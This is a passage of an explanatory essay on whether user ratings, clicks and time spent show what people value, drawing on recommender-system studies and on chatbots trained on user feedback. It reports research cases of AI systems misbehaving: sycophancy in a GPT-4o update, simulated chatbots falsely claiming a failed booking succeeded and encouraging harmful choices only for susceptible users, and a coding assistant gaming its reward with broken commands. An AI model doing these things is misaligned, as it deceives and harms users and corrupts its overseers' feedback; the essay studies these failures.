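A measure like this becomes a problem when a developer trains on it, because training favors answers that win more approval than their quality warrants. In Liang and colleagues' simulations, satisfaction rose steadily during training on immediate feedback while true utility fell. Economists and AI researchers call this pattern Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once it is a target. So even if ratings predict outcomes for today's model, a developer can't assume that they will do so for the next one if it was trained on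 those ratings.

The gap is clearest when users have to act on a claim before they can check it, such as a claim about a television's hidden features or the cause of a bug that a student doesn't understand. It was undetectable for feedback on a short email, perhaps because the writer can judge each suggestion immediately and ignore the bad ones.

Personal advice is harder to classify because the classification depends on what the user wanted. If Ruth mainly wanted someone to take her side, the encouraging answer did that, and her high rating would be accurate. But if she wanted to know whether to resign that night, she rated the answer without knowing that it had left out her bonus.

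## Do clicks and time spent show what people value?

Clicks and time spent come from real choices, so they are not subject to hypothetical bias. But they depend on impulse, habit, default settings and what other people are doing. As a result, people often use a product more than they want to, and some use products they wish did not exist.

Most of the evidence comes from social media, where companies have relied for years on behavioral feedback such as clicks, likes, time spent and return visits. Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos each person sees, predict these behaviors and favor the items with the highest predictions. This is called engagement optimization, and it treats each click or minute spent as a revealed preference.

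Each choice to click or keep watching has real but usually tiny stakes for the user. Someone who watches one more 30-second video has little reason to think hard about it, even if the videos add up to an evening.

### Defaults and the top of the feed

Some choices mostly reflect how a company has arranged the options. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with experts from seven large platforms. It cites an internal Meta document about a setting that hides like counts. When users had to turn the setting on themselves, 0.72% did, but when Meta turned it on for them, 35% left it on. If we read these choices as revealed preferences, we would conclude from the first figure that almost nobody wants to hide like counts, and from the second that about a third of users do.

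A post's place in a feed also affects how often people like or repost it. *Paper Skygest* (2026) found a strong effect in a feed that recommends academic papers on the social network Bluesky. Part of the effect may be due to relevance, if the feed put the most relevant posts first. But a recommender trained on those likes could rate posts as better just because they were shown first, and keep the same posts at the top.

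Users can also only choose from what is on the screen. A click on the least boring of five videos looks the same in the data as a click on a video that someone loves.

### A model of one video too many

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a social media user to a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. In their mathematical model of this mistake, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading behavior, not from pursuing profit.

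Suppose Nadia opens a video app. The model divides her into an impulsive self ("system 1") and a forward-looking self ("system 2"), and her visit works like this:

1. Each video is worth v to her on average, as long as she still wants to watch. It also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time.
2. After each video, there is a probability q that she still wants more. Otherwise she has had enough, and further videos are worth nothing to her.
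3. There is also a probability p that a video hooks her impulsive self, so that she watches the next one automatically. If it doesn't, her forward-looking self decides, and she leaves if she has had enough.
4. She opens the app only if she expects the whole visit to be worthwhile, including the videos she will watch on impulse.

On average she watches 1/(1 − q) videos that she wants and then p/(1 − p) that she doesn't. The first group gains her v − W per video, and the second costs her W per video. So

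videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Let W be 1, v be 1.5 and q be 0.9. If p is 0, Nadia watches 10 videos and gains 0.5 from each, for a net value of 5. Suppose the platform then favors videos that end on a cliffhanger, which raises p to 0.8 without making the videos any more enjoyable. She watches 4 extra videos that she doesn't want and loses 1 on each. Her visits get 40% longer, but their value to her falls from 5 to 1.

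| Feed | p | q | Videos watched | Net value to Nadia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| Some cliffhangers | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| Many cliffhangers | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Original, with more variety | 0 | 0.929 | 14 | 7 |

In the last row, the platform has instead added variety, so Nadia stays interested for longer. She again watches 14 videos, but now she wants to watch all of them. A platform that measures only how long she stays can't tell this improvement from the effect of cliffhangers.

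If p rises above about 0.83, the unwanted videos harm Nadia more than the others benefit her, and she stops opening the app. The platform would see her visits get steadily longer and then stop, a pattern that Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when only p can vary, the feed with the longest visits gives the user zero net value.

This result depends on Nadia foreseeing her own lapses. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), an experiment on social media use, found evidence that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. If Nadia underestimates p, she may keep opening the app after it starts making her worse off.

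The model also assumes that the forward-looking self is right about what has value. By definition, the videos Nadia watches on impulse after she has had enough are worth nothing, even if they make her laugh. Anyone who doubts that people have a rational inner self with the final say, as Infante and colleagues do, could object to this. The model describes what follows if people watch more than they want, but other evidence is needed to show that they do.

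### When longer use is a good sign

Engagement tracks value under some conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that choosing the feed with the longest visits gives users nearly the best available result if no content is very "moreish" (their word for a high p) and all items have about the same value (v). Suppose p is never above 0.05, v is always within 0.02 of 1.5, and visits to the best feed average 10 videos. Maximizing engagement then lowers the user's net value by at most 0.48, from a possible total of about 5.

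The condition about equal value matters even for people with perfect self-control. Someone learning to fix a tap may want to watch six instructional videos, given what the platform offers, but she would be better off with a single short one that taught her the same thing. Similarly, a chatbot that takes five messages to answer a question will record more use than one that answers immediately.

Increasing a feed's moreishness can make users better off if the more gripping videos are also more enjoyable, but only until the unwanted viewing outweighs the extra enjoyment.

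A platform can look for signs of which situation it is in. If visits get longer while fewer people come, the content is probably moreish. The platform can also suggest a break and see who leaves, because people who still want to watch will mostly continue. Or it can ask people whether their long visits were better than their short ones.

### Paying to use an app less

In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief based on their earlier paper, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe how they measured habit and self-control. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed software that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

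To measure habit, the team paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. If time spent depended only on how much people liked what was on the apps that day, the effect should have ended with the payments.

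To measure self-control, the team let some participants set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. The limits were optional, but 89% set one, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. They were willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three more weeks. Someone who never used an app more than she wanted to would have no reason to pay for this, because she could close the app herself.

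Someone may choose to scroll late into the night and also choose to pay for software that prevents it. Economists who want to go by people's choices then have to decide which ones count, as they did with Ruth's letter.

Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. Whether an extra hour on an app is a good sign may therefore depend on the user.

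The team guided participants through setting limits, so an ordinary setting buried in a menu would probably have had less effect. Cutting back also helped people less than one might expect from the 31%. The payments raised self-reported well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations, and the limits had no statistically significant effect on it.

People can overuse apps and still get value from them. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year in total, and they cite estimates that individual platforms are worth from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year to Americans. But those larger figures may have a problem unrelated to self-control.

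### Apps that users wish did not exist

A person can use an app deliberately and in moderation and still wish nobody had invented it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, describe an experiment on this with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everybody else kept using it. A random draw would later set the payment, and students would get the offer only if their answers suggested they would accept it, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

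The researchers then varied what other people would do. In one version, they would also ask all the other participants at the university to deactivate. In another, students said what it would be worth to them for all the participants, including themselves, to deactivate together.

| Average among current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
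| Payment needed to quit when others are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. These answers are consistent, because a student who leaves alone misses what her friends are talking about. Bursztyn and colleagues asked users why they kept using a platform they would rather see deactivated. The most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 40% for TikTok and 76% for Instagram.

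Behavioral feedback can't reveal this preference, because no student can choose a campus without TikTok. Each may be making the best choice available to her. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the brief, concludes that the standard measure of consumer welfare is positive for these platforms, but that welfare is negative once the harm to non-users is counted.

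The result is clearer for TikTok than for Instagram, where 46% of users would have paid for everyone to quit. Although 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having it on campus for four weeks, only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Some students may also have offered money because they thought the platform was bad for other people, so the amounts may not measure only their own welfare. Still, only 5% wanted a world without Maps, the comparison app, so the students weren't simply hostile to technology.

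AI assistants could produce a similar trap. A student might use one for every essay because her classmates do, even though she wishes that none of them had it.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement with what users say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users of Twitter, now called X. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the timeline Twitter had ranked by predicted engagement and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

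The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). Overall, users wanted to see the ranked tweets very slightly more than the recent ones (0.06), but they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less than the recent political ones (−0.18). Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the site with the ranked timeline, so time spent and stated preferences seem to conflict, at least for politics.

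Milli and colleagues then ranked each user's 20 or so tweets by that user's answers and kept the top ten. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's timeline. They were less partisan almost entirely because fewer came from the other side, and less hostile because fewer attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's timeline. In a variant, when a user had scored tweets equally, the team favoured those less hostile to the other side. This greatly reduced such hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

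Nobody used these new timelines, so the study doesn't show whether people would have enjoyed them or come back to them. There were also only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. Some users may have said they didn't want angry political tweets because that seemed like the respectable answer.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found a larger conflict among young adults who arranged their own news feeds. Their feeds resembled an engagement-maximizing feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did, so they must have tended to move down items that ranking for engagement would have moved up. Their feeds also included a similar amount of content from across the political divide, so letting people choose doesn't always narrow what they see.

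### Asking viewers what they think

Engagement today can even be a poor guide to engagement later. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some quality measures, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube did the opposite and demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and risen after three months. Companies usually test a new feature for a week or two before launching it, and a test that short would have given the wrong answer in both cases.

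Many platforms also survey people about particular posts and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop did this, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that it helped platforms keep users.

Newer evidence suggests that asking viewers directly can improve recommendations. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests. Viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the matches identified by Meta's earlier rules for inferring interests, compared with 63.2% for a model trained on survey answers. In a test with over 10 million users, adding the model's predictions to the ranking increased high survey ratings by 5.4%, reduced low ones by 6.8%, and increased engagement by 5.2%.

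What a company learns from a survey depends on the question it asks. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared three questions on a large social media platform in 18 countries: whether a video was worth the viewer's time, whether it matched her interests, and how likely she was to come back for more posts like it. Answers to the last question predicted whether people returned the next day better than answers to the other two, and better than engagement signals. That is useful to a company that wants people to return. But people can expect to return to things they don't value, as a smoker may when she correctly predicts that she will buy cigarettes tomorrow. If a company picks the survey question that best predicts use, the answers will have many of the same faults as use itself as a measure of what people value.

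Outside researchers have tested rankings designed to reduce hostility or provide better news. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test five of them on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people around the 2024 US election. Participants saw either the normal ranking or one of the five alternatives for up to six months.

On average, the alternatives reduced the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences (by 0.04 standard deviations), mainly because of two alternatives that added news or posts that challenge political stereotypes.

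So a feed can be better for politics but slightly less pleasant to read, while use goes up on one site and down on another. These effects were small, and the extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that less engagement means a better feed, or that survey answers will always favor the feed that is better for society.

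### In defense of clicks

Behavioral data is far more plentiful than survey data. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a satisfaction question that appears on about 0.5% of views on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. Fewer than 2% of those who see it respond, which gives less than one answer for every 10,000 views. A model has to predict the answers for the remaining views. One platform at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and real answers.

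Behavioral data also comes from the people affected. Nadia knows whether she is tired, has seen the joke before or needs to fix a tap, and her clicks reflect this, so nobody has to guess. Behavior and satisfaction evidently overlap a good deal. On Kuaishou, people who said they were satisfied with a video had engaged with it more than they usually did, and those who said they were dissatisfied had engaged less.

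People may not be able to list everything they like, either. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 news readers with what they clicked on. For 77% of them, the category they clicked on most was among their stated interests. But the average overlap between stated interests and most-clicked categories was only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two lists of five categories with two in common would score 0.25. A recommender that relied only on the stated interests would have missed much of what these people chose to read.

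Finally, people have less reason to try to impress others when they think nobody is watching. Someone who says in a survey that she wants serious news from all sides may click on celebrity gossip, and her clicks may be better evidence of what she wants. This applies better to clicks and viewing time than to likes and shares, which other users can see.

Sustained use is stronger evidence of what people value than a single click, because people have many chances to notice that they dislike something and leave. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds for three months, and their time fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. But habit and the fear of missing out can also keep people on a platform for that long, even if they dislike it.

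### How the two kinds of evidence go wrong

Pairwise comparisons and surveys fail in different ways from behavioral feedback.

| | Pairwise comparisons and surveys | Clicks and time spent |
|---|---|---|
| What gets too much weight | Whatever looks responsible, or stands out when two options are side by side | Whatever grabs attention, comes first or is hard to stop |
| Whose judgment it is | A paid rater's, or that of the few users who respond | The users' own, but mostly the heaviest users' |
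| Over what period | The moments after reading or watching | Seconds for a click, months for return visits |

Unless the platform corrects for it, behavioral data counts someone who watches 100 videos a day ten times as much as someone who watches 10, whereas a survey can give every user an equal chance of being asked. If the heaviest users also have the least self-control, the data will overrepresent the people whose behavior least reflects what they want.

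Behavior can be measured over a longer period than a rating, which helps when people need time to discover their mistakes. For example, a user who gives up on an exercise plan may stop asking that assistant for plans. But return visits depend on everything about the product, so it is hard to tell from them which answer was at fault.

Ratings and user behavior probably err in opposite directions on some features. Ruth's calm rater may give too much weight to caution, while Ruth's own clicks on Thursday night would give too much weight to her anger. On length, they may err in the same direction, because people in the PRISM dataset gave longer answers higher scores, and longer answers take longer to read. If ratings and reading time are both higher for the longer answer, the developer still doesn't know whether users would have preferred the short one.

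## What happens when chatbots are trained on their users' reactions?

Developers can train a chatbot on its users' reactions instead of paid raters' judgments. This has produced chatbots that get better reactions, but there is much less evidence that they are better for their users.

Thumbs and emoji, the reactions that companies collect most easily, are still statements. Like a vote on Arena, a thumbs-up doesn't change what the user gets. Retention, which is whether a user comes back the next day or the next month, measures behavior. Coming back takes time that the user could have spent on something else, so it is harder to do out of politeness, though she may do it out of habit.

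### Hearts on one message in a thousand

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta trained versions of its chatbot, Meta AI, partly on users' heart reactions. They argue that expert raters who follow a company's guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities.

Meta AI users can hold a finger on a message and choose a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. The team chose hearts as a training signal partly because users who gave them were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days after their first day, even after adjusting for how much they used the chatbot on that first day. Thumbs-up had a weaker link to retention, and thumbs-down was linked to lower retention.

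This doesn't show that a chatbot will keep more users if it earns more hearts. Someone who enjoys chatting to computers may give more hearts and come back more often, whatever the chatbot writes.

The team trained a reward model to predict the chance that a user would give a message a heart, using a million messages, 10% of which had received one. Because this kind of model learns from single answers, it can estimate an absolute score for each answer, which pairwise comparisons can't provide. But the score is only the chance of a heart, and the 999 in every 1,000 messages that get no heart must include many useful answers.

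The model predicted hearts very well. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained on hearts, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried them.

Meta then trained three versions of the chatbot on a mixture of rewards for safety, helpfulness and predicted hearts, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. The helpfulness scores came from a separate model trained on raters' pairwise comparisons. Meta randomly assigned users to one version and collected at least a million messages per version.

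| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is secure, but the 9.7% increase is less so. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and the calculation treats every message as independent, although one person can send many. An interval that accounted for this would probably be wider and may include zero.

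The helpfulness scores are predictions of what raters would say, so their fall doesn't prove that users got less help. Han and colleagues also note that effort put into raising one score leaves less for the others. Still, hearts and helpfulness had generally gone together before the training, and a 16% drop is a large loss if the raters were even roughly right.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Answers did not get longer, because the team had made the reward model's scores depend very little on length. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so the team considered it useful mainly for style. It also tended to penalize justified refusals, which users rarely give a heart.

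### Why farewells scored well

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation that has gone well. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The user was usually already pleased with the conversation and happened to put the heart on the farewell. The reward model learned only the correlation between farewells and hearts, so training made farewells more common, including in conversations that had no reason to end.

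In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and the most heavily trained version kept saying goodbye. In another, a user greeted the chatbot, which replied that it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version not trained on them.

The farewells themselves probably account for few of the extra hearts. The most heavily trained version used "bye" in about 21,000 more messages per million. Even if each of those messages were twice as likely as usual to get a heart, they would account for only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone.

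Training on time spent would probably have had the opposite effect, because a goodbye ends the visit. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. That might stop the needless farewells, but it relies on the same raters' judgments the project was meant to improve on.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and was also "fueling anger" and "urging impulsive actions".

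The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with other changes such as new uses of memory and fresher data. OpenAI thought each change looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

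OpenAI first tested the new version on a small number of users. In such tests it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the results were good. According to four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Users' stated preferences and their behavior therefore both favored a version that OpenAI withdrew within days.

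Some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI says these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' results, chose the users' results, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

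After the release, people complained publicly that ChatGPT was praising everything. It told one user, who had asked as a joke about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", that the idea had potential. But people who complain online are no more representative than people who press thumbs-up. OpenAI's account gives no figures on whether ordinary users' ratings fell, so most of them may have still liked the update. If so, OpenAI based its decision to withdraw the update on its view of how an assistant should behave, which it had already set out in its published rules, rather than on what users preferred.

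The episode is also a poor test of how much harm the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did, because OpenAI changed several things at once. The Times reports that the company's teams blamed the weight they had given to conversations users liked. But the version OpenAI restored had problems too, since it was one of the last couple of updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, described as too sycophantic.

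OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when user tests look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try new versions early. The promise about blocking launches is the most significant because users' approval is no longer enough to launch a model.

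### Coming back tomorrow

Three months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also said that the company had changed how it uses feedback and that a shorter visit is often a sign of success. But OpenAI still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

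OpenAI's experience in April is a reason to doubt this. If the employees who spoke to the Times are right, people came back more often to the version the company decided was bad for them. Return visits avoid some of the faults of time spent, since a chatbot can't increase them just by dragging out an answer, but they don't show whether a chatbot is a useful adviser or a flattering one.

OpenAI reports that its study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that extended daily use of ChatGPT was associated with worse outcomes for users, though this may be because lonely or unhappy people use it more.

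Commercial pressure has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing The Wall Street Journal, says Altman wanted "better use of user signals". That could mean rewarding every thumbs-up again or interpreting the signals more carefully.

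Some users never accepted the change. In early 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o altogether. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, and that people were protesting partly because they found its replacement cold. These users had known GPT-4o for a long time, so their preference wasn't a snap judgment. If we judge by choice, their loyalty is good evidence that the model gave them something they valued, but it doesn't show whether they were better off. The small percentage also doesn't show that everyone else preferred the newer model, because the newer model was the default.

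### A thumbs-up before the regret

Anthropic has checked which of its users' conversations get a thumbs-up. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, a chatbot might agree that someone's colleagues are spying on her, declare that her partner is a bad person, or write a breakup message that she sends word for word.

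Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk to beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Milder cases were more frequent in some areas, and about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least one moderate or severe risk.

To analyze thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the team used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. A Claude model sorted the conversations into categories, and the team compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each category with the share across all rated conversations.

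| What the classifier found | Share of ratings that were thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| A moderate or severe risk to beliefs, value judgments or actions | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had judged or acted against her own values | Well below average |

The second and third rows differ in whether the user knew that something had gone wrong. A person who believes in an imaginary conspiracy thinks the chatbot helped her discover it, whereas someone who regrets sending a scripted message to a former partner knows it was a mistake. This resembles the television experiment, where customers' satisfaction with a dishonest chatbot fell sharply once they learned what they had bought.

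But the low ratings in the third row partly result from the method. The classifier often relied on expressions of regret, such as a user saying that she should have trusted her intuition, and people who write that are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The result also doesn't show how often people regret following Claude's advice, because many would never return to the same conversation to say so.

The high ratings in the first row are also hard to interpret. Most of these conversations carried a risk of harm but showed no sign that it had occurred. A user who wants someone else to write a difficult message and gets a good one may have good reason to be pleased. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may have a lasting wish to defer to others. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer.

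The thumbs ratings show that users don't generally object to these conversations, but not that they would choose a distorting answer over a better one.

### Scoring answers to the same request

Another of the team's tests addresses that question more directly because it compares different answers to the same request. The team wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit answers that could distort the user's judgment. Claude wrote 32 answers to the last message in each, and another Claude model marked which ones made a judgment or decision that was the user's to make.

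The team then used a standard preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best answer from larger and larger random groups. As the groups grew, the share of distorting answers among those picked would rise if the model favored them and fall if it penalized them. The share hardly changed.

This is mildly reassuring about preference models, because training on this one apparently would not have pushed Claude strongly towards such answers. It would not have pushed Claude away from them either, so a developer who wanted fewer of them would need some other reward.

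The artificial conversations were much more extreme than ordinary ones, and the marking was unreliable. The marker sometimes approved an answer that gave the same advice as one it had marked as distorting, because the approved answer ended by telling the user that she knew best. Such errors could hide a modest preference in either direction.

### Two susceptible users in a hundred

An average can also look harmless when a few people get terrible advice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small AI models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by AI models.

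In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The simulated user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

In another setting, simulated users told the chatbot about a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs. Only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful choice. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged the harmful choice only with them.

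This happens because training rewards a chatbot for learning to tell users apart. Suppose that 98 users in 100 give a thumbs-up to sensible advice and the other 2 give one only when the chatbot encourages a harmful choice. A chatbot that always gives sensible advice gets 98 thumbs-up, one that always encourages the harmful choice gets 2, and one that adapts its advice to each user gets all 100. Because the harmful advice goes to at most 2% of users, an average over all users barely changes. In the 2% experiment, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

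Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another AI model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble and decided how the simulated users would react, so their experiments can't show how often this would happen with real people. They admit that one setting, in which users enjoyed the harmful choice and then rated the chatbot more highly, was unrealistic, but they reply that their argument holds as long as a few real users reward bad advice. It seems plausible that a few do, given how people in Anthropic's data rated conversations that had left them with false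 beliefs.

One advantage of using paid raters is that a chatbot usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn to exploit only weaknesses that raters have in common. A user's messages, however, may reveal that she is lonely, angry or easily persuaded, and a chatbot trained on users' reactions could learn to exploit that.

### Complaints and praise in chat logs

Users also react through their follow-up messages. If someone asks for a chart and then writes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", the first chart was not quite what she wanted. A follow-up like this is more informative than a thumbs-down because it specifies what was missing, and the user has a practical reason to write it.

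In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such reactions in two public collections of conversations. WildChat came from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats, and LMSYS came from an earlier version of Arena. The team labeled 109 conversations by hand and found that in the later stages of long conversations, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

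The rare praise was a poor guide to the quality of answers. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the team read them, they found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an improper request, and in LMSYS some used praise to coax it into harmful tasks. This is a clear case of strategic feedback, in which the user gives praise to influence what the chatbot does next rather than to rate its last answer.

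The team then tried to learn from the complaints. For each answer that had drawn a complaint, a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote a replacement, either from scratch or with the complaint in view. The team trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the replacements. An AI grader scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, and WildBench, a set of longer and harder requests. The two tests use different scales. With complaints from WildChat, the scores were:

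| Test and model | Replacements written from scratch | Replacements written using the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench, Vicuna | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildBench, Mistral | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the harder ones. With complaints from LMSYS, the gains on short questions were smaller or absent, and the losses on harder ones remained. Simply rewarding answers that users had praised and penalizing those they had criticized also gave mixed results, and made Vicuna worse on the harder questions.

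One explanation is that a complaint often adds a wish that wasn't in the original request. A model trained to label the axis before anybody asks learns to guess at unstated wishes, which may make it worse at following clear instructions. When a reward model compared the two kinds of replacement for LMSYS, the one written with the complaint won only 19% of the time if the reward model was given just the original request, and 48% if it was also given the complaint. So some of the apparent harm may come from grading answers without information about what the user wanted.

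The data were also noisy. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to identify complaints on a large scale. On the conversations they had labeled by hand, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Programming may be a more favorable case, because programmers leave better evidence of what they found useful. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding assistant, Composer, on how users respond. According to a summary on daily.dev, users kept Composer's changes to their code 2.28% more often as a result, and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Keeping a change is stronger evidence than giving a heart, because the programmer has to work with the code afterward.

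Composer still learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the assistant issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands to avoid a bad score. It also learned to delay changes by asking unnecessary questions. Cursor argues that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, because people trying to get something done will notice. That argument is reasonable for a broken command, which fails in front of the user, but much weaker for a bug that appears months later, or for advice like the encouragement to resign, where the user may never learn what the other answer would have told her.

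## Can survey answers and behaviour correct each other?

Survey answers and real choices can correct each other to some extent, because they tend to have different errors. Economists use surveys to learn how people trade one feature off against another, and real choices to learn how often people buy anything at all. Combining the two gives better forecasts of what people will do, but it is less useful for finding out what is good for them, because any fault in the behaviour carries over into the corrected survey answers.

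Economists also have ways to make survey answers more accurate in the first place, and some could help with ratings of AI answers.

### Warnings, oaths and reminders

The easiest method is to give people a script to read before the questions. In it, researchers warn them that people in surveys often say they would pay more than they really would, and ask them to answer as if the choice were real. Economists call this "cheap talk", borrowing game theorists' term for communication that doesn't bind anybody.

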